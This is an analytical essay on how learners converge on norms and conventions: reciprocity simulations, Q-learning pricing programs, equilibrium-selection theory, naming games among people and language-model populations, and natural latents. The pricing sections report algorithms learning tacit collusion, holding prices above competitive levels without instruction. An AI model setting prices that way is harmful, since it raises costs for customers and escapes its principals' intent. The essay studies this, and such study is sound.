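The main simulations had 2,500 learners with random starting strategies, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1/2. All probabilities stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, which has the same effect as a small rate of mistakes. When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in constant defection, with payoffs near zero. When the rates varied evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, the population approached generous tit-for-tat. Learners nearly always cooperated after their partner cooperated, and did so about half the time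 after their partner defected. That strategy earns about 0.499 a round, almost as much as unconditional cooperation.

Both populations become less cooperative at first. With random strategies, *r* is as likely to be negative as positive, so cooperating doesn't improve a learner's payoff, and learners reduce both *p* and *q*. Fast learners soon defect nearly all the time, while slow learners have barely changed. From then on, a slow learner plays mostly against defectors and rarely has a cooperative move to respond to, so its reciprocity has little effect on its payoff. Against a population of pure defectors, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. The slow learners therefore become unforgiving but stay highly reciprocal. When all learners learn at the same rate, the population loses its most reciprocal strategies before this stage.

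The remaining reciprocators have a large influence because one cooperative move between two of them sets off a long run of cooperation. The formula for a learner's gain from becoming more reciprocal therefore divides by (1 − *r*₁*r*₂)², where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two players' degrees of reciprocity. This multiplies the gain by about 28 if both are 0.9, compared with 2.4 if both are 0.6. Once reciprocity has spread, learners also gain by becoming more forgiving. Forgiveness rises to about 1 − *c*/*b*, at which point *r* equals *c*/*b* and nobody gains by cooperating more or less.

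Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by switching the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had started with varied rates still reached cooperation when they gave everyone the same low rate, and one that had started with equal rates still ended in defection when they introduced variation.

They also proved that some distributions of reciprocity determine the outcome, whatever the learning rates. Suppose everyone's forgiveness is at its minimum. If the population average of (*br* − *c*)(1 + *r*) is positive, and forgiveness stays at its minimum, all the learners reach tit-for-tat. If the average is negative even when each positive term gets the largest possible weight, they all end in constant defection. For example, suppose some learners have an *r* of 0.9 and the rest have an *r* of 0. With the payoffs above, the theorem guarantees tit-for-tat if the first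 group makes up more than about 40% of the population, and defection if it makes up less than about 0.7%. Between these limits, it guarantees neither. Neither simulated population met either condition when it entered this stage, but the one with equal learning rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900.

Varied learning rates also help cooperation recover. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with equal rates. The populations with varied rates always recovered, and those with equal rates never did.

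Repeating a run with a large population would usually produce the same outcome. With 1,000 learners, the payoffs and the spread of learning rates almost completely determine whether the population cooperates, while with 10 learners, identical settings often lead to different outcomes. Part of the consistency in large populations comes from the small range of strategies. These learners respond only to the partner's last move, so they can't discover penance or win-stay lose-shift, which also depend on a player's own last move.

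### Programs that set prices

Two firms that sell similar products face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Both would profit from high prices, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had programs play this game using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method.

A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. Here a situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the last period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, and so 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

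new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The program usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by choosing at random, which it does less often over time. This method would find the best reply to a rival with a fixed strategy, but it has no such guarantee when the rival is learning too, as Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*.

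Calvano and colleagues' programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level but somewhat below the monopoly level. They didn't communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The effect weakened as more firms competed but remained substantial with three or four.

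Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs that differed only in their random numbers. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The average pair ended at about 1.78, two thirds of the way up, but pairs commonly ended as low as 1.69 or as high as 1.86. About 60% of the pairs held their prices constant, and the rest repeated a cycle of prices.

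Each pair had also learned a way of responding to price changes that worked only with that partner. When Calvano and colleagues matched programs from different runs, the programs' share of the extra monopoly profit fell from 85% to about 20%, and it recovered only partially with further learning. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned learning off and then rematched the programs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Prices fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the programs were mismatched in how they returned to that price, not in the price itself. Two communities whose norms require different lengths of penance would have a similar problem.

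Some of the variety comes from the number of prices the experimenters allow. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso divided the same range into 200 prices instead of 15, without lengthening the training, nearly every pair ended at almost exactly the same level, 23% of the way to the monopoly price.

### Whether punishment keeps prices high

Calvano and colleagues interpreted the temporary price wars as punishment, which would make the high prices an example of the folk theorem. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute this. In their replication, the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*, as other researchers had already found. In nine out of ten pairs of algorithms, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point.

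Neither finding rules out punishment. An equilibrium strategy can punish any departure from the agreed price, upwards or downwards, and prices also return to the old level after punishments of limited length. Calculating what a program could earn by deviating gives stronger evidence. A price cut lasting one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the original study. But the best plan against the partner's fixed strategy, which could involve deviating repeatedly, raised profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have gained this way, so most pairs were not in equilibrium. Their prices stayed high because the programs had stopped exploring before they found the profitable plans.

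Training for longer may bring programs closer to an equilibrium. In five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4%. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a more advanced method, neural networks that choose from a continuous range of prices. It could reach collusion in about 50,000 periods instead of about a million. In 36% of simulations, the programs learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable, but Frick didn't apply the stricter test of repeated deviations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) identifies three types of strategy that can produce high prices among Q-learning programs, only one of which is grim trigger.

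We can learn little from these experiments about how often real firms' programs collude. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Even at Frick's faster pace, a program that changed its price every hour would need about six years to learn. But Frick also describes a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in which average margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. Margins didn't change significantly when only one station had adopted one.

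### Which payoffs learners can reach

Theorists have found that common learning rules can reach almost all of the outcomes the folk theorem allows, even though an equilibrium may exist without any learner ever finding it. In 2023 Clemens Possnig analysed programs that choose how much to produce instead of what price to charge, known as Cournot competition. According to *Learning to Charge More*, Possnig showed that these programs reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability if they can respond to more than the last period's price.

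Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem*, obtained a more general result for games where players remember a limited number of rounds. Players who use gradient learning or one of several related methods can reach any payoffs the folk theorem allows, as long as they start close enough to strategies that produce those payoffs. A 2026 revision, with Possnig as a fourth author, extends the result to Q-learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, two groups that use the same learning rule could therefore settle on equal shares or on a split of 4 and 1.5, depending on where they start. The theorem doesn't determine how many starting points lead to each outcome.

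### Testing beliefs and exploring

A different kind of learning rule can select an outcome regardless of the starting point. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, designed one that works as follows:

1. Each player forms a belief about the others' strategies and plays a nearly optimal reply to it for a long period, called an epoch.
2. At the end of the epoch, each player may run a statistical test of whether the others' behaviour fits the belief.
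3. A player whose belief fails the test replaces it with a random one.
4. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but with a small probability explores by drawing a new belief anyway.

The test removes any state in which players are wrong about each other. When their beliefs are accurate and each plays a nearly optimal reply, they are close to a Nash equilibrium. Exploration then determines which equilibrium lasts. A player explores with probability ξ raised to the power *f*(*V*), where ξ is a small number, *V* is the payoff the player expects and *f* is an increasing function. Wang and Wu call *f*(*V*) the transformed value. Players who expect higher payoffs explore less.

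If *V* is a player's average payoff per round, *f*(*V*) = *V* and ξ = 0.01, then under a norm that gives the players 3 each, a player whose belief has passed the test explores about once in a million tests. Under a norm that gives them 1.5 and 4, the worse-off player explores about once in a thousand. Since one player's exploration can end a norm, the unequal norm breaks down far sooner. Wang and Wu proved that as ξ approaches zero, the stochastically stable states are exactly the near-equilibria in which the lowest value of *f*(*V*) among the players is as high as possible.

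Changing the exploration rule changes the equilibrium. Suppose the players are patient and remember enough to come close to any payoffs in the kite, and that player 1's rule now halves the payoff before using it in the formula. The table compares four norms under the original rule and the new one.

| Average payoffs | Lowest transformed value, same rule for both | Lowest transformed value, player 1's payoff halved |
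|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | **3** | 1.5 |
| 3.75 and 1.875 | 1.875 | **1.875** |
| 1.5 and 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When both learners follow the same rule, they end up with equal shares. Under the new rule, player 1 is harder to satisfy and keeps disrupting equal sharing, so the players spend most of their time at a norm that gives player 1 twice as much. The stage game and the set of equilibria are the same in both cases.

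Wang and Wu also apply their theorem to Cournot competition. If firms are patient, remember enough periods and observe each other's output accurately enough, the learning rule can be set up so that every stochastically stable outcome gives every firm more than the lowest profit any firm earns under competition. With identical firms, profits can come close to the monopoly level. Producing the competitive quantity in every period is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, but it isn't stochastically stable under this learning rule.

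The result requires much more of the learners than Q-learning does. They must know the payoffs and the rules of the game, and start and finish their epochs together. The selection criterion also concerns only payoffs, so it doesn't distinguish between two ways of punishing a defector that leave the worst-off player equally well off.

### Too little and too much exploration

Exploration can also determine whether learners cooperate at all. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players' actions change their environment. In one example, two players share a prosperous environment in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5. If either defects, the environment degrades and both get nothing until it recovers, which takes 20 rounds on average. A player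 who defects against a cooperator therefore gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, but then misses many rounds of cooperation.

The learners gradually favour actions that have brought higher returns, but a term in their learning rule pushes them back towards choosing at random. When this push is weak and the players care enough about the future, there are two stable outcomes, one mostly cooperative and one mostly defecting, and only about half of the possible starting strategies lead to the cooperative one. With a moderate push, the players try cooperation often enough to escape defection, so every starting point that allows both actions leads to the cooperative outcome. A very strong push makes them choose almost at random, which also undermines cooperation.

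Even moderate increases in exploration don't always help cooperation. The 2025 review of algorithmic pricing describes research in which Q-learning programs that explored enough didn't collude at all. The firms failed to cooperate, which benefited their customers.

### Whether the game or the learning rule selects

The models differ in what makes defection costly and in what determines the outcome.

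| Model | What makes defection costly | What differs between outcomes | What determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and Plotkin | Partners cooperate less afterwards | Cooperation or defection | Payoffs and variation in learning rates |
| Calvano and colleagues | Price wars, though these may not deter the best deviations | Prices and responses to price changes | Chance events during training |
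| Wang and Wu | Punishment by the other players | How players divide the gains | Each player's exploration rule |
| Geng and colleagues | A degraded environment | Cooperation or defection | Strength of exploration and starting strategies |

Cooperation lasts in most of these models because defecting now lowers a player's later payoffs. That loss usually comes from other players' responses, but in Geng and colleagues' example it comes from the environment, and neither player needs to respond to the other's last move. The pricing programs are a partial exception because many of them kept prices high even though a cleverer program could have profited by deviating.

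The payoffs limit what a learning rule can achieve. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, cooperation became more common as the benefit of cooperation increased relative to its cost, and at some low ratios no amount of variation in learning rates produced it. The payoffs also determine how forgiving the cooperative population becomes. Learners eventually forgive about half of all defections if the benefit is twice the cost, and about three quarters if it is four times the cost. Two populations with the same payoffs but different mixtures of fast and slow learners should therefore become equally forgiving, provided both reach cooperation.

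How players divide the gains depends more on the learning rule. In Wang and Wu's model, identical firms with identical rules share equally, but a firm whose program explores more readily than its rival's at the same profit can end up with the larger share of the market.

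## Naming games among people and language models

In the pricing and sharing games of the previous section, payoffs helped determine which outcome lasted. They can't do so in the naming game, because every name a group could agree on has the same payoff. Members of the group meet in random pairs, and both partners name the same object at the same time. Both earn a reward if the names match and receive a penalty if they don't. Each player learns only what their partner said, and nobody gains anything extra if the whole group agrees.

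If there are ten possible names, the game has ten equilibria in which everyone uses the same name, much as Lewis's signalling game has more than one perfect code. In the standard theoretical model, each name is equally likely to become the one everyone uses.

### Experiments with people

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited people online and asked everyone in a group to name the same pictured face. A match earned each player 50 cents and a mismatch cost 25. In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, all players were using one name by about the 22nd round. Groups of 48 and a group of 96 also reached agreement. In a survey afterwards, every respondent from these groups knew the winning name, but none knew how many people used it.

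When each person could instead meet only the same four others, players matched more often at first, but different parts of the network settled on different names. After 25 rounds, none of these groups had agreed on a single name. On average, about a third of a group's members used its most popular name.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, then tested how large a minority it takes to replace an established name. They divided 194 people into ten groups. Once a group had agreed on a name, confederates of the researchers began giving a new one every time. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the members, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups they made up 25% to 31%, and in all five most of the others adopted the new name. In one case, a single additional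 confederate made the difference between failure and success. The researchers don't expect 25% to be a universal threshold, because their model predicts a lower one if, for instance, people remember fewer past rounds.

People can also become better at coordinating without becoming attached to a particular convention. In Mohan and Biro's *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (2026), pairs of people developed a shared ranking of colours. When an experienced player joined a new partner, the two formed a convention faster but didn't reproduce the experienced player's earlier ranking.

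### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with copies of a language model. Each copy, or agent, received a description of the game, a list of ten letters to use as names, and a record of its last five rounds. Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The description mentioned one partner but not a larger group. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, usually in groups of 24.

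All four models formed conventions, and all but the oldest did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also agreed.

However, the letters didn't win equally often, partly because individual agents preferred some of them. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, most started with A, and A always won. When A was not on the list, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choices, yet some letters still became the convention much more often than others. The order of the list can't explain this, because the researchers shuffled it for every agent in every round. They call the effect collective bias, meaning a preference that appears in the group's outcomes but not in agents tested alone.

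### How memory creates a bias

To find the source of the bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. With no memory, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. In its second round, it still treated the two letters alike, nearly always repeating a letter that had matched and switching to its partner's letter after a mismatch.

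A difference appeared in the third round, among agents that had failed to match their partners twice. Agents that had chosen Q and then M, while their partners chose the other letter each time, went back to Q 45% of the time. With the letters swapped, agents went back to M 85% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the letters made no difference to the model. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56.3% of the time in this round.

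Repeated pairing enlarges this lead. If two agents meet at this stage, both choose M with probability 0.563², or about 0.32, and both choose Q with probability 0.437², or about 0.19. M therefore accounts for 56% of choices but 62% of matches. Agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just matched, so M gains a larger share of the next round's choices and a still larger share of its matches.

The same bias makes some conventions easier to overturn than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always chose the other. The share of committed agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2, and it was larger when the group had started with the favoured letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q moved to M without any committed agents. As in Young's theory,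 one of two equally good conventions lasted longer because agents were less likely to depart from it.

### Why large groups reach the same result

With a bias of this size, a small group's choice depends partly on luck. If each of 24 agents independently chooses M with probability 56.3%, M will be the less common choice about one time in five. With 1,000 agents, this happens less than once in 10,000 times. Because all the agents start with empty memories, a large group develops in nearly the same way in every run.

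Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how the result changes with group size. Running a language model for every choice would have taken too much computation, so they first recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible sequences of up to five rounds. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations, with eleven pairs of words.

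The favoured word won a larger share of runs as groups grew. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold was two agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". A few combinations of model and word pair didn't always reach agreement. For example, large Llama populations never settled on "old" or "young".

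A single agent's preference did not reliably predict which word a group would settle on. Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, reverse it, or create one where there had been none. A Llama agent on its own favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4 tended towards "her", while populations of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o tended towards "his".

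### Networks and mixed populations

Changing who meets whom seldom changes which word wins. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents on several kinds of network, in populations of 1,000 to 100,000. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that reached agreement in every run, the same word won most runs whatever the network. Agents with four neighbours took up to twelve times as long to agree as agents who could meet anyone, but unlike the people in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, they had up to 100,000 rounds to do so.

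Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in at least 95% of runs. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. Both settings had the same agents and payoffs, and large populations were equally predictable in each, but they converged on opposite words. Networks also affect how secure a convention is, since committed agents can overturn it most easily from the most connected positions.

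Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, studied populations that mixed a strong, a medium and a weak model from the same family in equal numbers. Each model had a different meaningless five-letter string, which filled its agents' memories at the start. In all seven families tested, the population settled most often on the strongest model's string. With only two models, the larger one's string won between 67% and 83% of the time, depending on the family. Results were much more even among three models of similar size from different families, whose strings won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs.

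Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly each model follows the majority in its memory. If 60% of the strings in an agent's memory are the same, the agent might repeat that string 60% of the time or 90%. Stronger models are closer to the second case, so they keep repeating their original string for longer. Weaker models shift towards that string, which wins even though it is no better than the others.

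When populations of a single model started with empty memories, different strings won in different runs, which Minegishi and colleagues attribute to chance. So collective bias may depend on the names available, since ordinary words and letters carry associations from a model's training text that random strings may lack.

### Comparison with human behaviour

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve small models with freely available weights. Ten of them formed conventions. Six did so within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect a convention, while the standard theoretical model typically needs about 2,000. Five of these six cases have full records, and in all five the agents matched from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list.

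The agents seemed to agree without any negotiation partly because they had all seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, the same five models took between 75 and 129 interactions to agree, though they still settled on the same names as before. A shared preference for certain names accounted for the rest of their earlier speed.

The models also differed from people in how they abandoned conventions. Bin Tareaf could estimate the minority needed to overturn a convention for seven models. None of the estimates fell in the human range of 21% to 25%, as two were 20% and five were 30% or more. Some models were also sensitive to details unrelated to the game. Agents based on Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described their character, and in none when a table gave the same description.

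### Whether the models already knew the experiment

Language models may have learned from the many published papers on naming games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that Flint Ashery and colleagues' agents may have just reproduced known results. They showed the game's description to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most recognized it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a choice that has worked. Fewer predicted that the players would all converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the original program made agents discard other names after a match, which by itself pushes them towards agreement.

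In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that discarding names is a standard part of the game and doesn't explain how pairs that have agreed on different names end up with the same one. They also asked several models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was that they faced one player. The textbook advice for playing against a single partner is to keep the first name that works. If all agents always did so, different pairs would hold on to different names and the group might never agree. That advice also wouldn't lead Llama 3.1 agents to abandon a name they had all agreed on.

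The reply is convincing about which name wins. No published experiment gives a model a reason to prefer M to Q, and the favoured word differs between models presumably trained on much the same literature. Bin Tareaf also found that a model's ability to identify an experiment didn't predict how it behaved. The objection about discarding names is also weaker, because the agents in the group-size simulations kept a full record of their last five rounds and still reached agreement. But the reply doesn't settle why agents coordinate at all. Repeating a name after a match and copying the partner's after a mismatch is a sensible policy, and a model could have learned it from descriptions of such games.

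### Agreement that comes from the learners

Large populations of GPT-4o agents tend to settle on "his" in the "her" and "his" game because the agents are copies of one model and share its bias. The game itself does not favour "his", since its payoffs treat the two words identically. Repeating the experiment with Phi-4 would show this.

This complicates Anagnou and Salge's repeated-runs test for norms. If every run uses the same kind of learner, an arbitrary convention can look like the only possible one. People differ, but they share many habits of perception and memory, so separate societies could also agree on an arbitrary rule for reasons unrelated to the problem it solves. A better test would vary the learners while keeping the game fixed.

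## What the cases share: equilibrium set, enforcement logic or particular norms

Separate runs of the naming game can agree because the learners share a bias, while identical pricing programs can settle on different prices. The number of equilibria therefore doesn't determine whether two groups end up alike. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Number of equilibria | What selects one | Does another run or society agree? |
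|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma with patient players | Infinitely many | Nothing in the folk theorem | It need not |
| The same game, when players prefer simple strategies | Infinitely many, with payoffs on two lines | Simplicity, but only in part | It need not |
| The same game, with mistakes or renegotiation | Infinitely many | Evolution with rare mistakes favours efficient play | More on payoffs than on punishments |
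| The same game in the laboratory | Infinitely many at high δ | Strategic risk and early experience | Often on whether to cooperate, less on how |
| Ultimatum game | One for every split | Local norms, and perhaps different preferences | No, average offers range from 25% to 57% |
| Calls for two predators | Two perfect codes and some useless ones | Early successes | Half the time |
| Driving sides | Two | History and neighbouring countries | Not always |
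| Crop shares | Many | Local custom, and partly the soil | Usually within a village, often not between villages |
| Meeting without communication | One for every meeting place | What stands out | More within a culture than between cultures |
| Chicken | Three, or infinitely many with shared signals | The signal and how people read it | It depends on where each population starts |
| Price-setting programs | Many, though most pairs reached none | Chance events in training | No, prices and responses both vary |
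| Naming game | One for every name | Luck in small groups, shared bias in large ones | Reliably only in large groups of one model |

In nearly every case, two groups could face the same problem, both solve it, and still follow different rules. When groups agree on an arbitrary rule, they usually share something besides the payoffs. For example, copies of one language model have the same bias, and people from one culture notice the same landmarks.

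### Three candidates for what converges

The cases might still share the cooperative equilibrium set, which contains all the equilibria of a repeated game that leave every player better off than mutual defection. They might share the enforcement logic of these equilibria, in which the other players detect a deviation and the deviator loses more later than it gains now. The most ambitious possibility is that they share a particular norm, such as equal shares with one round of penance for a defector.

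The equilibrium set is objective, in that anyone who analyses the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a given δ will find the same one. But this agreement is among people who study the game, and the players may know nothing about it. Each pair of pricing programs learned one way of responding to price changes, without learning what other pairs could have done. Two societies could therefore have the same equilibrium set and no rule or idea in common. They might not even have the same set, because it depends on details. In Benoît and Krishna's game with declining patience, a small change in one payoff emptied the set.

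The cases share an enforcement logic that players can use. Grim trigger, penance and passwords all make a defector lose later, but this similarity is close to true by definition. If selfish players cooperate in equilibrium when cheating would benefit them today, cheating must bring them a larger loss later. The evidence is mixed on whether real groups reliably develop such arrangements. Students in 16 participant pools punished low contributors to a similar degree, but bystanders' willingness to fine a stingy proposer varied widely between societies.

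The enforcement logic doesn't cover every case either. A driver who switches to the wrong side of the road risks an immediate collision, so nobody has to punish the driver afterwards. In most pairs of pricing programs, a cleverer program could have profited by deviating, yet prices stayed high. If we stretch "enforcement" to cover the driver, it means only that nobody gains by departing alone, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

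Of the three, particular norms are the least shared across the cases. The strongest candidate for a shared norm is equal division of a windfall between two people with no relevant differences, and even that doesn't hold in some small-scale societies.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell offer a precise way to ask which features of the world different minds can be sure of sharing. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they see but may explain it using different latents. A latent is a quantity in someone's model that they don't observe directly, such as the bias of a die. Suppose the observers agree on how to divide what they see into parts, X₁ to Xₙ. A latent Λ is a natural latent over those parts if it meets two conditions:

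- Mediation: once we know Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can recover Λ from any one part alone, so Λ = *f*ᵢ(Xᵢ) for every *i*.

The bias of a die meets only the first condition. The rolls are independent once we know the bias, but we can't learn it from a single roll. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph roughly meets the second, since almost any small patch of the frame shows it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both. We can learn it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us no information about the details of a distant one.

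Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use to make the parts independent. When there are two parts, X₁ and X₂, Bob's latent must account for all the information they share. Alice can work out her latent from either part alone, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it.

The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once he knows X₁ it can tell him nothing more about X₂. He could also use X₂. So if Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, she must be able to recover hers from each part alone. The two conditions are necessary and sufficient for this guarantee, and small errors in meeting them cause only small errors in translation.

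However, a natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if the parts become independent once we know some quantity that we can calculate from each part.

### An illustration with villages

In an invented region of a hundred villages, each village once tossed a fair coin to decide whether people repay harvest help with labour or with grain. People break their village's rule in a tenth of their dealings. Every village punishes violations, but an observer arrives who doesn't know the rules and thinks it equally likely that all the villages punish violations or that none does.

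Five dealings are usually enough to learn a village's rule, because there is a 99% chance that most of them will follow it. Learning about punishment takes longer, since the observer has to see a violation. The probability of at least one violation in fifty dealings is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The table shows the observer's expected uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

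| Question | Before any observation | After fifty dealings in the first village |
|---|---|---|
| What is the first village's rule? | 1 | Almost 0 |
| What is the second village's rule? | 1 | 1 |
| Do people in the region punish violations? | 1 | 0.005 |

If the parts are the hundred villages, the enforcement pattern is very nearly a natural latent. An observer can almost certainly infer it from any one village, and once the observer knows it, one village's record gives no further information about another's. The local rules are not a natural latent, because nobody can infer the second village's rule from the first village.

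The result depends on how we divide the world into parts. If each part is a batch of fifty dealings within a single village, the local rule and the enforcement pattern together form an approximate natural latent. A villager and a visitor who both watch that village for long enough can therefore agree about its rule, even though the rule is a historical accident.

The example also assumes that either all the villages punish or none do. If each village had tossed a second coin to decide whether to punish, enforcement would be as local as the rule. If neighbouring villages had instead copied each other's rules imperfectly, knowing that people punish would no longer make the villages independent. Knowing the full list of rules would, but no single village would reveal that list, so there would be no natural latent over the villages. If every village had copied one rule perfectly, that rule would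 be a natural latent, however arbitrary it was.

A natural latent also isn't necessarily what someone most needs to know. A traveller who has to repay a favour in the second village needs the local rule, while an anthropologist planning visits to other villages would rather know whether people punish. *Natural Abstraction*, a post about which information agents with different goals would choose to keep, uses a theorem of David Blackwell's to show how little such agents must agree on. One summary is at least as good as another for every goal only if we can produce the second from the first by discarding information or adding noise. We can't derive either the local rule or the enforcement pattern from the other, so neither is better for everyone.

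### Convergence under shared pressures

The May 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis. It argues that learners develop the same abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and that their abstractions might diverge if those pressures changed. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which came to look alike because they all had to swim fast. Their shape also depended on having a spine. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different.

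Its main example is image recognition. Ordinary classifiers label normal photographs as people do, but a barely visible change can make a classifier label a picture of an apple as a toaster. Tests on normal photographs don't reveal this difference. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions. Fooling these classifiers took changes that also made sense to people, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud to make it look like a mountain.

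Cooperative groups can hide differences in the same way. Two communities that require different lengths of penance look identical until somebody defects.

Some replies to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* question whether its distinction is clear. One commenter says that the evolution of wings in different animals and the physics of flight are "two sides of the same phenomenon", because the wings wouldn't have evolved without the physics. Another argues that the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to use few resources, are practically universal, and that the claim would lose the strength that made it interesting if learners had to share further pressures before they agreed. This commenter still guesses that "good", as people understand it, is not a natural abstraction.

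The reply about wings is persuasive for physical concepts but less so for norms. Air constrains every flying animal in the same way, whereas much of the pressure on a cooperator comes from the other players, who may be following any of several norms. A third commenter expects learners trained on chess to share many representations, and those trained on an open-ended strategy game to depend more on the path they took. Repeated games seem closer to the strategy game in this respect.

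Even if the pressure to predict well is universal, the pressures behind human morality may not be. Another reply traces moral instincts to life as an intelligent primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. It suggests that human cultures would share an idea of "good" that intelligent social insects might lack. The enforcement logic may also be limited, since it matters most among individuals who are tempted to cheat each other and expect to meet again.

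Evidence from AI systems doesn't settle how universal shared abstractions are. Wentworth and Lorell cite research suggesting that modern neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes how researchers there re-examined this idea, questioned what the similarity scores meant, and found a more complex picture.

### Values and the things they are about

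People could also share the concepts their values depend on without sharing the values. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the inputs to people's values are latents in their models of the world. For example, someone who wants their children to be safe cares about children and safety, not about the positions of atoms. Wentworth is more confident that these inputs are natural abstractions than that human values are, mainly because values can differ so widely between distant cultures.

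The division fits the crop-sharing villages well. Landowners and tenants everywhere could agree on what a harvest is, who did the work and how much each side received. They need these shared concepts to argue about whether the tenant should get half or two thirds, but the concepts don't determine which share to choose.

Beren Millidge is more optimistic about values. In a December 2025 keynote, Millidge asked whether human values could survive competition among very many AI systems, and argued that much of human morality came from competition. Cooperative groups can defeat isolated individuals, so they benefit from affection, which supports cooperation, and anger, which makes people punish cheats. Societies then turn these drives into teachable ideas such as honour and justice.

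Millidge expects competition to produce recognizable values only under certain conditions:

- The agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain from dealing with each other.
- Defection and deception are possible, which gives the agents a reason to develop values that discourage them.
- They remember past dealings and have reputations.
- They can communicate well.
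- They can't calculate the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules such as "thou shalt not steal".

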